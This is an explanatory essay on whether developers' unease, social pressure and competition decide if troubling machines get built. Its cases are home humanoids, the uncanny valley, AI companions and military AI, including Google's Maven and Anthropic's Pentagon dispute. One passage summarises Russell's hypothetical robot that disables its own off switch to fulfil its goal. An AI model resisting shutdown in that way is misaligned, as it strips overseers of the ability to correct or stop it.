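# Would developers build machines that trouble them? Reluctance, social pressure and competition

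## The claim and what it assumes

Warnings about advanced robots and artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe a machine that becomes more capable than the people around it, does something they do not want, and cannot be stopped. One answer is that nobody would deliberately build a machine that troubled its own makers, and that colleagues, customers and the public would stop anyone who tried. The opposing answer is that competition leads people to build and sell things they would rather not, because a rival who goes ahead will take the market, the funding or the credit.

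Both answers are about motives, and three terms help distinguish those motives. Reluctance is a developer's own unease about making or releasing a system, whether moral, aesthetic or about safety. Social pressure is the penalty that colleagues, staff, customers, the press or the public impose on a developer who goes ahead. Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects if it holds back and a rival goes ahead. Anyone who expects troubling machines never to appear assumes that reluctance and social pressure will together outweigh competitive pressure.

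### The claim at its strongest

Engineers at a company that makes household robots dislike menacing machines about as much as anyone else does. They work beside each prototype for months before a customer sees it, so they are the first to find it unpleasant, and they are also the people who can change it. If they don't, few people will pay for a robot that alarms them in their own kitchen. Even a purely selfish company would drop the product because it would be unprofitable, so the argument doesn't require the engineers to be especially good people.

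The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is himself worried about AI, put the commercial point vividly in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). If one badly designed domestic robot cooked the family cat for dinner, he wrote, the domestic robot industry would be out of business. A scandal that ruins every maker gives the careful ones a reason to restrain the careless. (It also has a weak side: the careless firm bears only part of the loss it causes, so it has less reason to take care than the industry as a whole would like.)

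No single author seems to have made the whole argument in this form. Several well-known scientists have made parts of it.

### Who has argued something close to it

Rodney Brooks comes nearest to making this claim. He directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, founded the robot company iRobot, and in 2002 published *Flesh and Machines*, a book about how robots will change people. In Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002), an interviewer asked him how likely people were to create monsters. Brooks answered that people would build robots one after another over several decades and decide along the way what they liked in them. When robots became uppity, "we'll put controls in them". He found the idea of a fiendish genius building a Frankenstein robot alone about as plausible as somebody building a 747 in his backyard.

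Brooks did not rule out a machine with dangerous wants. In the same interview, he saw no reason in principle why robots could not have emotions or a desire to survive. His confidence rests on the choices builders will make and the pace at which they will have to make them. He returned to the pace in an essay for *The Singularity* (2008), by Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, an IEEE Spectrum special report on the idea that machine intelligence will one day pull far ahead of its makers. Brooks expected the usual economic and sociological forces to make machines more intelligent with each generation, while people stayed a step ahead by putting the same technologies into their own heads and bodies. He relies on economic forces to keep progress gradual, but in the argument from competition, those same forces make developers hurry.

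In 2017, Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* that arrogant and unpleasant machines would come first, then annoying ones, then grumpy ones, then machines less belligerent than an evil superintelligence, all long before any such superintelligence. People would adjust the machines, and the world around them, at each step. Customers would prompt some of these changes. Brooks wrote in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that people judge how clever a robot is by its appearance and will not accept one that is less clever than it looks.

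The psychologist Steven Pinker gives the shortest version of the claim. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he imagines a malevolent, all-powerful, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" and offers the remedy "Don't build one." He adds that people clever enough to design an omnipotent AI would hardly give it control of the universe without testing it. He also wrote that he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the breadth of a human mind), partly because it would be "commercially dubious". The premise that no such project existed was doubtful even in 2018, when OpenAI and DeepMind both gave general intelligence as their goal, and it is plainly false now.

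Pinker's argument from the history of safety is stronger. His 2019 book chapter, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, reports that death rates from accidents at work, at home and on the roads have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the accident statistics and used what they learned to write regulations and improve designs. This is real evidence that a society can make its engineers careful. But the method needs enough accidents to produce statistics, and each accident has to be small enough that everyone else can learn from it. The writer James Barrat chose harsher examples when he answered Brooks and Google's Eric Schmidt, who had both defended AI against public alarm. His *What Do Bhopal And Chernobyl Have To Do With Artificial Intelligence?* compares AI with a pesticide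 plant and a nuclear reactor, where people learned the lesson after others had died.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador are often grouped with people who make this claim, but they argue from evolution. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), they argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI never went through natural selection, so they think it has no such instinct or urge to dominate and will serve whatever goals people set. This argument doesn't require developers to be reluctant to build troubling machines. LeCun and Zador think people will almost certainly turn AI into weapons, which implies that some developers will build such machines on purpose. LeCun also thought the debate was premature. In a remark that opens The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019), he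 said "we are arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody has the beginnings of a design for an autonomous and reasonably intelligent machine.

### Two builders with doubts

Benjamin Kuipers is a computer scientist whose own field scares him on some days. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers (2006) imagines that his lab builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday. Everyone leaves to celebrate the Nobel prizes they expect, without shutting down the computers, and returns around noon on Monday, 72 hours later. If the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, it has had the equivalent of more than 8,200 years to think. In that time, it might have decided to destroy humanity, to leave, or to be good.

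Kuipers adds that he does not worry about this all that much, because the machine would more than likely have gone insane from boredom. He does not say that he or his colleagues would hold back. The story is a thought experiment and partly a joke, so it is no guide to how likely any of this is. It is more useful as testimony that a builder can find the work frightening and still do it.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, distrusts the builders' judgement more openly. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that he told a panel at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, "You cannot leave this to the roboticists. We are an arrogant crew." He said researchers think they know best and need help from policymakers and others. He proposed only that researchers applying for National Science Foundation grants explain the social implications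 of their technology. No ethics panel would review the explanation, and it would not limit their research, but Arkin hoped that writing it would help them come to grips with where their work was heading. The claim assumes that builders already feel uneasy, whereas Arkin seems to think many of them will need prompting.

### Five assumptions

Neither man refutes the claim, but between them they bring out how much has to go right. Reluctance keeps a troubling machine out of the world only if all of the following hold:

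- The unease comes in time.
- It tracks the real danger.
- The uneasy person can stop the work.
- Nobody else builds the thing.
- The troubling property is deliberate, meaning that the makers chose it, and not emergent, meaning that it appeared in training or use without anyone choosing it.

People may start to worry about something only after they are attached to it, as when a family's puppy grows into a fifty-kilo dog that the children love. Brooks argues that robots will give more warning than that, because annoying machines and then grumpy ones will come first, and for hardware he has a good case. In his MIT Technology Review essay, he points out that the US Air Force still flies bombers from the early 1960s, and that one maker of factory controllers aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. He adds that web companies put out new features almost hourly, because new code costs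 next to nothing to deploy. So the people around a robot may have years in which to grow uneasy, while the people around a program may have much less time, in Kuipers's extreme case only a weekend. Even a gradual progression may fail as a warning, because people may simply get used to annoying machines and then to grumpy ones.

Builders can fear the wrong thing, like a nervous flyer who reads text messages while driving to the airport. According to *Flesh Machines*, students in Brooks's laboratory usually found it unsettling when Kismet, a robot head with facial expressions, recalibrated itself, because it suddenly stopped seeming lifelike. The routine was harmless, and a dangerous system might cause no such unease. People can also be very confident in their misplaced unease. Pinker recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned a class of graduate students not to work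 on automatic speech recognition because its only conceivable application was government surveillance. Pinker's own view, that laws and norms decide how much a state spies on its citizens and technology has almost nothing to do with it, is debatable. But Weizenbaum was certainly wrong that speech recognition had only one conceivable application. In the Salon interview of 2002, Brooks listed it among the uses of AI that people no longer notice.

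The third assumption is that developers who are troubled by a machine have the authority to stop it. In a large organisation, the engineer who works most closely with the machine seldom decides its future, and may only be able to complain or resign. Even Weizenbaum, a well-known scientist, could do no more about speech recognition than advise students not to work on it.

Other people then built it. Brooks's 747 is a serious reply to this, because an airliner takes a factory and thousands of people, and few groups could make one. How far the comparison holds depends on what the machine costs to build and copy. If many groups could build it, the least reluctant one decides whether it exists (this is the lone-builder problem, or the "unilateralist's curse" in the literature), and each of the others can tell themselves that refusing would achieve nothing.

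The claim is hardest to defend when a machine has properties that nobody chose. Russell's Scientific American essay describes a robot with one instruction, to fetch the coffee. The robot cannot do this if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. Russell and LeCun would agree that no engineer gave it a survival instinct, but Russell argues that it does not need one, since almost any goal supplies a reason to stay switched on. Advising engineers not to build a machine that resists being switched off is not much help if they don't realize they are building one.

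Pinker replies that working out what people mean is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to misread its orders so badly. But he also insists that being smart is different from wanting something. If he is right, a machine might understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else. Russell's robot and Pinker's reply are both arguments, with no experiments behind them. In a longer version of his 2017 essay, Brooks allowed that some versions of the worry about machines that do not share human values could be true, though his example was the advertisements that follow him around the web after he buys an airline ticket. In the 2008 report by Zorpette and colleagues, he recalls asking Peter Norvig, then a senior Google scientist, whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network. Norvig said it had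 not, but the question makes sense only if builders do not choose everything that their systems do.

### Build, internal use and release

The question of whether developers would "make" such a machine combines three decisions: whether to build it, whether to use it inside their own organisation, and whether to release it, which means giving outsiders access. A developer with qualms can stop before any of these.

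Pinker's "Don't build one" concerns the decision to build a machine. His other assurance, that engineers test a technology before they put it to use, concerns use and release, and assumes that somebody has already built the machine. In Kuipers's story, the danger arises when the staff forget to switch the machine off, without any release or much of a decision to use it.

The robot Kismet is a gentler example. Brooks said on the radio programme Fresh Air (*Rodney Brooks*, 2002) that the students who had designed it, and who worked in the same room, sometimes had to switch it off because it kept peering at them and whining. They felt compelled to respond even though they knew it was a mere machine. Their discomfort interrupted the robot's use but did not end the project, and two students went on to work on teaching it language.

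Different forces bear on each decision, roughly as follows.

| Decision | Against going ahead | For going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Conscience, staff who object, law | Curiosity, prestige, funding, rivals |
| Internal use | Conscience, staff, liability for accidents, law | Savings and faster work, curiosity, rivals who already use theirs |
| Release | Customers, reputation, liability, law, staff, conscience | Revenue, prestige, further funding, rivals |

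Most of the stronger restraints apply only after a machine has been built. Customers cannot refuse a product that no company has offered them, and a court needs an injured party. During the building, a developer may face little except conscience and the opinion of colleagues, while the work already brings rewards. Kuipers's imaginary team expects Nobel prizes without having sold anything. Builders also do not always share the public's taste. Brooks wrote in 2008 that one of his dreams was a robot that people would feel bad about switching off, as if they were ending a life. Plenty of people would find that machine troubling.

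People who hesitate can also face social pressure. At the panel where Arkin called his profession arrogant, the think tank's president, Robert Atkinson, accused some of the speakers of Luddism, or hostility to machines. FedScoop reports that Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, lamented the idea of limiting innovation and asked what does not eventually carry some danger. A young researcher in the audience could reasonably have concluded that voicing doubts would hurt their career.

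Rivals differ from the other forces because they change what a developer loses by waiting. Revenue, prestige and curiosity would tempt even a developer with no rivals, but it could move slowly, because a year of extra testing would lose it only a year of sales. With a competitor close behind, the same year might lose it the market or the credit for being first. This is a race, a contest that rewards being first and in which caution slows a developer down. A developer in a race has to weigh its unease against a guess about what a rival is about to do.

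## Lifelike robots and AI companions

Home robots should be an easy case for the view that unease prevents troubling machines from being built, because the people who find a robot eerie are also its potential buyers. AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or lover, are a harder case, because their users often enjoy them and many of their critics would never have bought one. This suggests that unease restrains makers when buyers share it, but much less when users enjoy a product that bothers other people.

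### The uncanny valley

Masahiro Mori, a roboticist at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, described the unease in a 1970 essay. *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), the authorised English translation, plots how much affinity people feel for a thing against how human it looks. An industrial robot arm is near the bottom left of the graph because it looks nothing like a person and people feel little affinity for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is halfway up the first peak. Past that peak, affinity drops below zero, and this drop is the uncanny valley. The curve then climbs to a second, higher peak, where Mori put healthy human beings.

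Masahiro Mori's main example from the uncanny valley was a prosthetic hand. It can have wrinkles, veins and fingerprints, and pass for a real hand until somebody shakes it and feels a cold, limp grip. Movement makes the eeriness worse, and small errors in movement are enough to cause it. A robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its designer found that a smile slowed to half speed looked creepy instead of happy.

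Mori advised designers to aim for the first hill and accept a moderate likeness. He pointed out that spectacles look nothing like eyeballs but can suit a face very well, and he thought a stylish artificial hand might become fashionable in the same way. He was writing mostly about how the hand affects the person who shakes it. The wearer may well prefer a realistic hand, because most people who see it will never touch it.

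Asked about the origin of the uncanny valley in an interview, *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), Mori recalled that he had disliked wax figures since childhood and that the new electronic hands gave him the same feeling, although no robots looked human yet. He described the valley as advice to robot designers, not really a scientific statement, and said that his essay had drawn no response when it appeared. At 85 he was still telling designers to stop at the first peak, before the valley.

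### Tests with robot faces

Maya Mathur and David Reichling tested the idea on real robots. Inverse reports that they collected 80 robot faces and asked people to rate how mechanical, how human and how likeable each one looked. Likability dipped for faces somewhere between mechanical and human. The dip also appeared in an investment game where participants decided how far to trust each robot with money.

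Mathur, Reichling and colleagues then ran a larger study, *Uncanny but not confusing*, with photographs of 122 robots and 60 people. At six colleges and universities in four countries, 358 participants rated each face on a scale from −100 (extremely mechanical) to 100 (extremely human-like). In a separate session, they rated how pleasant or creepy it might be to deal with the robot in an everyday situation, such as asking a question at a museum's information booth. The researchers fitted a curve to the average ratings.

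| Point on the curve | Human likeness | Likability |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
| Second peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

The curve has roughly the shape that Mori drew, but the results count against his advice. Likability is negative even at the first peak, and very few of the plainly mechanical faces got a positive score. Mathur and colleagues warn that a maker who deliberately keeps a robot mechanical might severely limit its social success. Mori also expected the bottom of the valley to be at near-perfect copies, but these participants most disliked faces that they rated as more mechanical than human.

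The same study also counts against the popular explanation that people dislike a face when they can't tell whether it is human. Participants disagreed most about whether faces were human when the likeness score was around 42.5, but on average they did not dislike those faces. They nearly always recognised the most disliked faces as robots. So a maker probably cannot remove the eeriness just by making it obvious that a robot is a machine.

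These were still photographs of faces without much expression, and the participants' average age was 21.5, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about how people would react to a moving robot in the home. The broader evidence that people react badly to some human-looking things is fairly strong. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) pooled 247 results from 72 studies and found an average effect of about one standard deviation (Hedges' g = 1.01), which is large for psychology. The biggest effect, 1.46, came from studies that distorted faces on purpose, which no manufacturer would want to do. But studies that compared distinct things, such as existing robots, animated characters and people, still found an effect of 1.20.

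*Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, used stricter criteria, including only studies in which people saw a real robot, or a picture or video of one, and answered the same standard questionnaire. That left 49 studies with 3,556 participants. People liked robots more as human likeness increased, at least from low to medium, but researchers had tested too few highly human-like robots to tell whether liking then fell. Half of the samples had 21 people or fewer.

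This is hard to reconcile with the curve for faces, where likability was already falling among robots that looked mostly mechanical. Perhaps a body and some sensible behaviour make up for an unpleasant face, or perhaps "medium" likeness means different things on the two scales. Designers can be confident that a badly judged face will put people off, but much less confident about which degrees of human likeness will avoid this.

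### Who took Mori's advice

Rodney Brooks, whose confidence in builders' choices was central to the original claim, made his own robots look mechanical. In the Newsweek interview *Not Quite HAL 9000, But It Vacuums*, Baker (2008) asked him whether people become concerned when a robot is too humanlike. Brooks said that a child would immediately recognise a still picture of one of his laboratory's robots as a robot, but that in motion it could get even sceptics to respond socially, at least for a few seconds. He contrasted this with the "super-realistic" robots that groups in Asia and the United States were building, including one that looked like Albert Einstein and another like a television reporter. He found those weirder because their realistic faces raise expectations that the robots soon fail to meet.

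Robots with metal exteriors could also have this effect. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, a conversation on the website Edge, Brooks recalled that his humanoid Cog seemed "eerily human" to people although it had very little inside it. When Cog heard a sound, its eyes jumped towards the source and its head turned to follow. Brooks said that he had not quite expected this reaction. It was, in a small way, an emergent property that would be hard to spot in a design. It did not deter him, and his laboratory went on to build other robots that looked people in the face.

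Despite Mori's warning, some of his former students went on to lead a project to build a lifelike robot. This was HRP-4C, an adult-size humanoid from a Japanese government institute. Mori named it when Kageki asked whether any robot had crossed the uncanny valley, but then wondered whether it still had a bit of eeriness. He didn't seem to mind his students' involvement. He said that some projects were aiming for the far side of the valley, "and that's fine", though he thought the margin for error was narrow and saw nothing interesting in an exact copy of a person.

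These replicas are evidence against any simple version of the claim, because people built them knowing that others might find them creepy. They fit the version about buyers better, since a research group doesn't need to sell a replica to thousands of households and can learn from visitors who recoil. Replicas have also remained rare, although cost and technical difficulty would explain that just as well as unease would.

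Social pressure on roboticists has changed greatly within one lifetime. Mori remembered that around 1970 people thought it frivolous for a university to work on a "toy". He also recalled that applying to the education ministry for a robot project was too embarrassing, and that his students worried about their careers. By 2012 young people were going to university specifically to study robotics. Disapproval from colleagues may delay a technology without stopping it, and in this case it had little to do with whether robots were unsettling or dangerous.

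### Robots for the home

Companies that hope to sell humanoids to households have mostly avoided making them look too human, as Mori recommended. The start-up Figure AI makes what the Deccan Herald calls "C-3PO-style bots", after the polite metal android in Star Wars. Its competitor 1X Technologies gives its home robot, NEO, a soft knitted suit and a very plain face. The buyer explanation predicts these choices, because customers can see a robot's face before paying for it, and a company will quickly find out if the face puts them off.

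Other sources of unease are harder to remove through design. 1X offered NEO for $20,000, with delivery in 2026. The robot had limited autonomy, and the company planned to have employees control it remotely at times while teaching it new tasks. A knitted suit does not change how people feel about a stranger looking around their kitchen through a robot. Aaron Prather, who directs robotics work at the standards body ASTM International, called teleoperated humanoids in homes "new territory".

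Start-ups also have to please investors, not just customers. Brooks warns that a robot that looks more capable than it is may still win funding, because investors believe its abilities will catch up with its appearance. A humanoid body leads people to expect that the machine can do whatever a person can. In theory, the market for such a machine is enormous, and Elon Musk has called building these robots at scale "the infinite money glitch". Figure alone had raised almost $2 billion since 2022. A company with that much money can operate for years before customers have much influence over it.

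### A danger that doesn't look eerie

Brooks also warned in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that full-size walking humanoids are not safe to be near. Most of them balance by pumping energy into their legs with powerful motors whenever they begin to tip. If the correction works, the energy drains away as the legs push against the ground, but if it fails, the robot falls with its limbs moving fast and hits anyone in the way. Cutting the power then doesn't help, because the limbs are already moving.

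Half-size humanoids feel safe, and Brooks has walked within centimetres of them, but he argues that this experience misleads people about full-size ones. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass (2³ = 8), so he estimates that it needs at least eight times the energy. The true figure may be higher, because the taller robot's weight also falls from twice the height. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a walking full-size robot. (The Deccan Herald reports his advice as 3 feet, less than a third of that distance.) He adds that the companies know this, and that their videos hardly ever show a person close to a walking humanoid.

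Not everyone accepts his warning. Prather told the Deccan Herald that humanoids are not inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, and a representative of 1X said that new mechanisms made NEO "uniquely safe and compliant around people". Factories can also keep a humanoid in a separate area, as they do with many other industrial robots. Separation is not much use in a home, where a robot has to be close to an elderly person to help them out of bed.

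Brooks also has a commercial interest in the argument, since he co-founded a company that makes wheeled robots for warehouses. But he has tried the cautious approach himself. Rethink Robotics, which he co-founded in 2008, sold two robots called Baxter and Sawyer that had arms and a torso, did not walk, and were safe enough for people to work beside. Researchers liked them, but the company never succeeded commercially. Industry observers told the newspaper that the safety mechanisms had made the robots less precise, while Brooks blames a design that buyers found too unfamiliar. If the observers are right, customers did not value the safety enough to accept the loss of precision.

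A dispute at Figure bears on whether a worried employee can stop the work. In November 2025 its former head of product safety sued the company, claiming it had fired him after he tried to introduce stringent safety guidelines. Figure denies this and says it dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit is only one side's account, so it can't establish that the company overruled a justified fear, but it does show that even a head of product safety can lose his job and end up in a legal dispute with the company over safety.

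In a footnote to his essay, Mori guessed that the sense of eeriness is an instinct that protects people from nearby dangers, such as corpses and animals of other species, rather than from things like windstorms and floods. This is speculation, but it would explain why people might notice an eerie robot more readily than a dangerous one, since a home robot's face triggers the instinct and the energy in its legs does not. Makers who remove everything eerie from a humanoid may encourage people to stand too close to it.

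### Companions that users enjoy

In July 2025 Musk's company xAI added an animated companion called Ani to the app for its chatbot, Grok. Ani looks like a young woman from a Japanese cartoon, flirts with the user, and becomes more sexual as the relationship goes on. Many people found this distasteful, but an engineer who disliked Ani would have struggled to argue that it would hurt sales, because these features were part of its appeal to users.

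A cartoon also avoids the uncanny valley. Mori hoped that nonhuman designs would let people relate comfortably to machines, and Brooks found that sceptics responded to robots that nobody could mistake for a person. Makers of companion chatbots can use such designs to encourage attachment. Users would then not feel the eeriness, which is one of the feelings that might have made a lonely person stop using the chatbot.

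Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should not build "seemingly conscious AI", meaning a system that shows the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it has any inner life. He objects to people becoming attached to such systems, and fears that many will believe the illusion and campaign for the rights and welfare of machines. He expected these systems to appear because developers deliberately build them that way, mostly with existing techniques, so he was asking developers to choose not to. His critics can reply that nobody knows how to rule out consciousness in a machine, and that training a system to deny having feelings would not settle whether it has them.

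Microsoft has acted on at least part of this. In October 2025 Suleyman said the company would not provide erotic chatbots, and in the same month it gave its Copilot assistant an optional animated face, a small blob. Refusing probably cost Microsoft little revenue, because it earns much of its money from employers who don't want erotica on office computers. It also held a large stake in OpenAI, which had just announced the opposite policy.

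In August 2025 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, and he answered that OpenAI had not yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. But in October he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, starting in December. His stated reasons were that OpenAI had become better at handling the risks to users' mental health and that it should treat adults like adults. Competition from xAI may have influenced the decision, but the evidence is circumstantial.

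Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, replied in the New York Times that the company should show evidence that it had dealt with those risks rather than ask the public to take its word. OpenAI missed the December date and then postponed the feature again. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns about the effects of sexualised AI.

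OpenAI's retreat from adult mode is the best evidence against the explanation about buyers. The company had good reason to expect that many users would enjoy the feature, yet people who were not its customers helped to stop it. Investors and staff may have had this influence because OpenAI needed their money and their work, while a newspaper critic could only embarrass it. OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects at the time, so the objections may have ended a plan that was already losing support. Users could still get erotic chatbots from xAI or smaller companies, much as Google's decision to withhold face search did not stop Clearview from building it.

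In China, the government has made part of the decision for companies. In draft rules published in December 2025, the country's internet regulator told providers of human-like AI services not to design them to replace social contact or make users dependent, and to remind people that they were talking to a machine. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike agents that users could customise. Both companies had offered these agents until the rules were about to apply, so their own reluctance probably doesn't explain the withdrawal. The rules applied to both from the same day, so neither had to worry about losing users to the other by complying, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI had no such protection when they held back.

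## Armed robots and military AI

Developers with qualms about military work rarely get the protection from rivals that China's rules on AI companions gave ByteDance and Alibaba. This is because the government is their customer as well as their regulator, and it may want what troubles them. Several have still refused such work since 2014. Most of them gave up less than the headlines suggested, and the armed forces usually found another supplier.

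### Promises not to arm robots

In August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, promised not to build armed robots that "remove humans from the loop". It was probably the first company to do so, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014). Co-founder Ryan Gariepy explained in writing that the technology could kill indiscriminately and spread rapidly, and that early prototypes already existed (Design Engineering, *Clearpath Robotics vows ‘No killer robots’*). Clearpath kept its military customers and continued its military research.

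A commentator in HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies* expected the promise to lose Clearpath business in the short term, since armed forces were among its main customers. That may have been right, but the company was giving up possible revenue from a product it didn't sell, which is easier than giving up a contract. It did well enough for Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, to buy it in 2023. Clearpath made much less progress towards the international ban it also wanted. In 2017 Gariepy and other founders of AI and robotics companies wrote to the United Nations, and Clearpath Robotics (2017) quoted his complaint that the discussions were still being delayed three years after his first letter.

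The KAIST boycott of 2018 put outside pressure on a developer. KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened a research centre for AI and national defence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Times Higher Education reported that Korean media had linked the centre to unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Foreign researchers also distrusted Hanwha itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI and robotics researchers boycott KAIST* (2018) reports their complaint that it made cluster munitions and a sentry gun, the SGR-A1, which they considered fully autonomous. Norway had excluded Hanwha from its state investment fund on ethical grounds ten years earlier, but the company evidently stayed in the arms business.

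In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), AI researchers from 30 countries threatened to stop working with the university. The threat was serious because a research university needs visitors, joint projects and the good opinion of foreign colleagues, and the signatories would have lost very little by carrying it out. Shin quickly replied that KAIST had no intention of developing killer robots and would do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who had organised the boycott, called it off, although Fortune (2018) reports that he still had "a few question marks".

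It is unclear what the researchers prevented. If Shin was telling the truth, KAIST had never planned the weapons they feared. The centre survived, and NDTV reported that it would work on command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and software that recognises and tracks objects. Such software could help a weapon find its target whether or not a person approves the shot. Walsh didn't oppose all military research, and The Engineer's *AI and robotics researchers call off boycott of KAIST* quotes him as saying that AI had plenty of good military applications. The boycott did produce a public promise that foreign colleagues could hold KAIST to, though experts still disagree about how much control counts as "meaningful".

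By 2022 people were also worrying about robots that anyone could buy. Videos had appeared of commercial robots with guns attached, and The Robot Report noted that well-known companies had made some of the robots. That October, Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, published an open letter against the practice with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) reproduces their promise not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others in doing so. Scott wrote in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* that Open Robotics had spent part of the previous year debating the problem with the other companies.

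The signatories had both moral and commercial reasons to sign. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said society would not broadly accept robots unless the public could trust them. A video of the company's Spot robot with a gun on its back could hurt sales to factories.

The promise also left out armed forces, the most important customer. Fortune (2022) reports that the signatories still saw a use for armed robots but did not want private citizens and companies to have them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the pledge did not rule out working with armed forces. In 2021 it had pointed out that Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and has a subsidiary that makes tanks and develops unmanned weapon systems.

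### Armed robot dogs

A competitor, Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia, had already shown a robot dog with a rifle mounted on its back at an army trade show in Washington in October 2021. SWORD Defense Systems made the gun. Ghost's chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said afterwards that his company didn't make weapons and would not tell its government customers how to use the robots. Ghost did not sign the 2022 letter. In 2024 the South Korean arms company LIG Nex1 bought a majority stake in Ghost.

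Parikh's position makes it much easier for engineers to live with their reluctance. One company makes a walking machine, another makes a rifle, and an army decides to combine them, so no engineer has to feel responsible for the whole weapon. Ghost's willingness to sell also meant that the six signatories could not keep legged robots away from armed forces, even if they had wanted to.

Chinese developers went ahead too. By December 2022, as Michigan Tech noted, a Chinese company had made a robot dog that a drone could drop into place with a machine gun on its back. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers using robot dogs with rifles during a joint exercise with Cambodia. The robots looked like those made by Unitree, which had signed the letter. Unitree has denied selling robots to the Chinese army. That could be true even if the robots were Unitree's, because the company sells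 its robots openly, and an army could buy them through a dealer and fit its own guns. To prevent that, a maker would have to control resale or build technical limits into the robots, and a state with good engineers could probably get around both.

### Google leaves and comes back

The public usually can't see military software the way it can see an armed robot, so the first objections tend to come from staff who know what their code is for. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. Google employees learned of this in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to end the contract and keep Google out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned.

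In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Pichai then published AI principles in which the company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

This is probably the clearest success for social pressure in military AI. Google could easily afford to lose the Maven contract, but its AI engineers were hard to replace. In October 2018 it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary security certifications. The protest did not stop Maven, though. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence customers,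 took on much of the work, and in 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million.

Google removed its weapons clause in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, along with the rest of its list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change in a company blog post, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

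Hassabis and Manyika wrote about competition between countries, but Google was also competing with other companies for the Pentagon's business. In the summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, each won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In December the department launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google's staff had probably lost some influence since the Maven protest. In April 2024 the company had fired dozens of employees over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which gave others a reason to hesitate before organising another petition.

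### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic resisted the Pentagon for longer than Google had, although it had done military work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

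These limits were contract terms, separate from Anthropic's general safety policy. The company had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses", and in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered his officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not had in mind when they wrote the existing laws, so a promise to obey those laws would protect Americans less than it seemed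 to.

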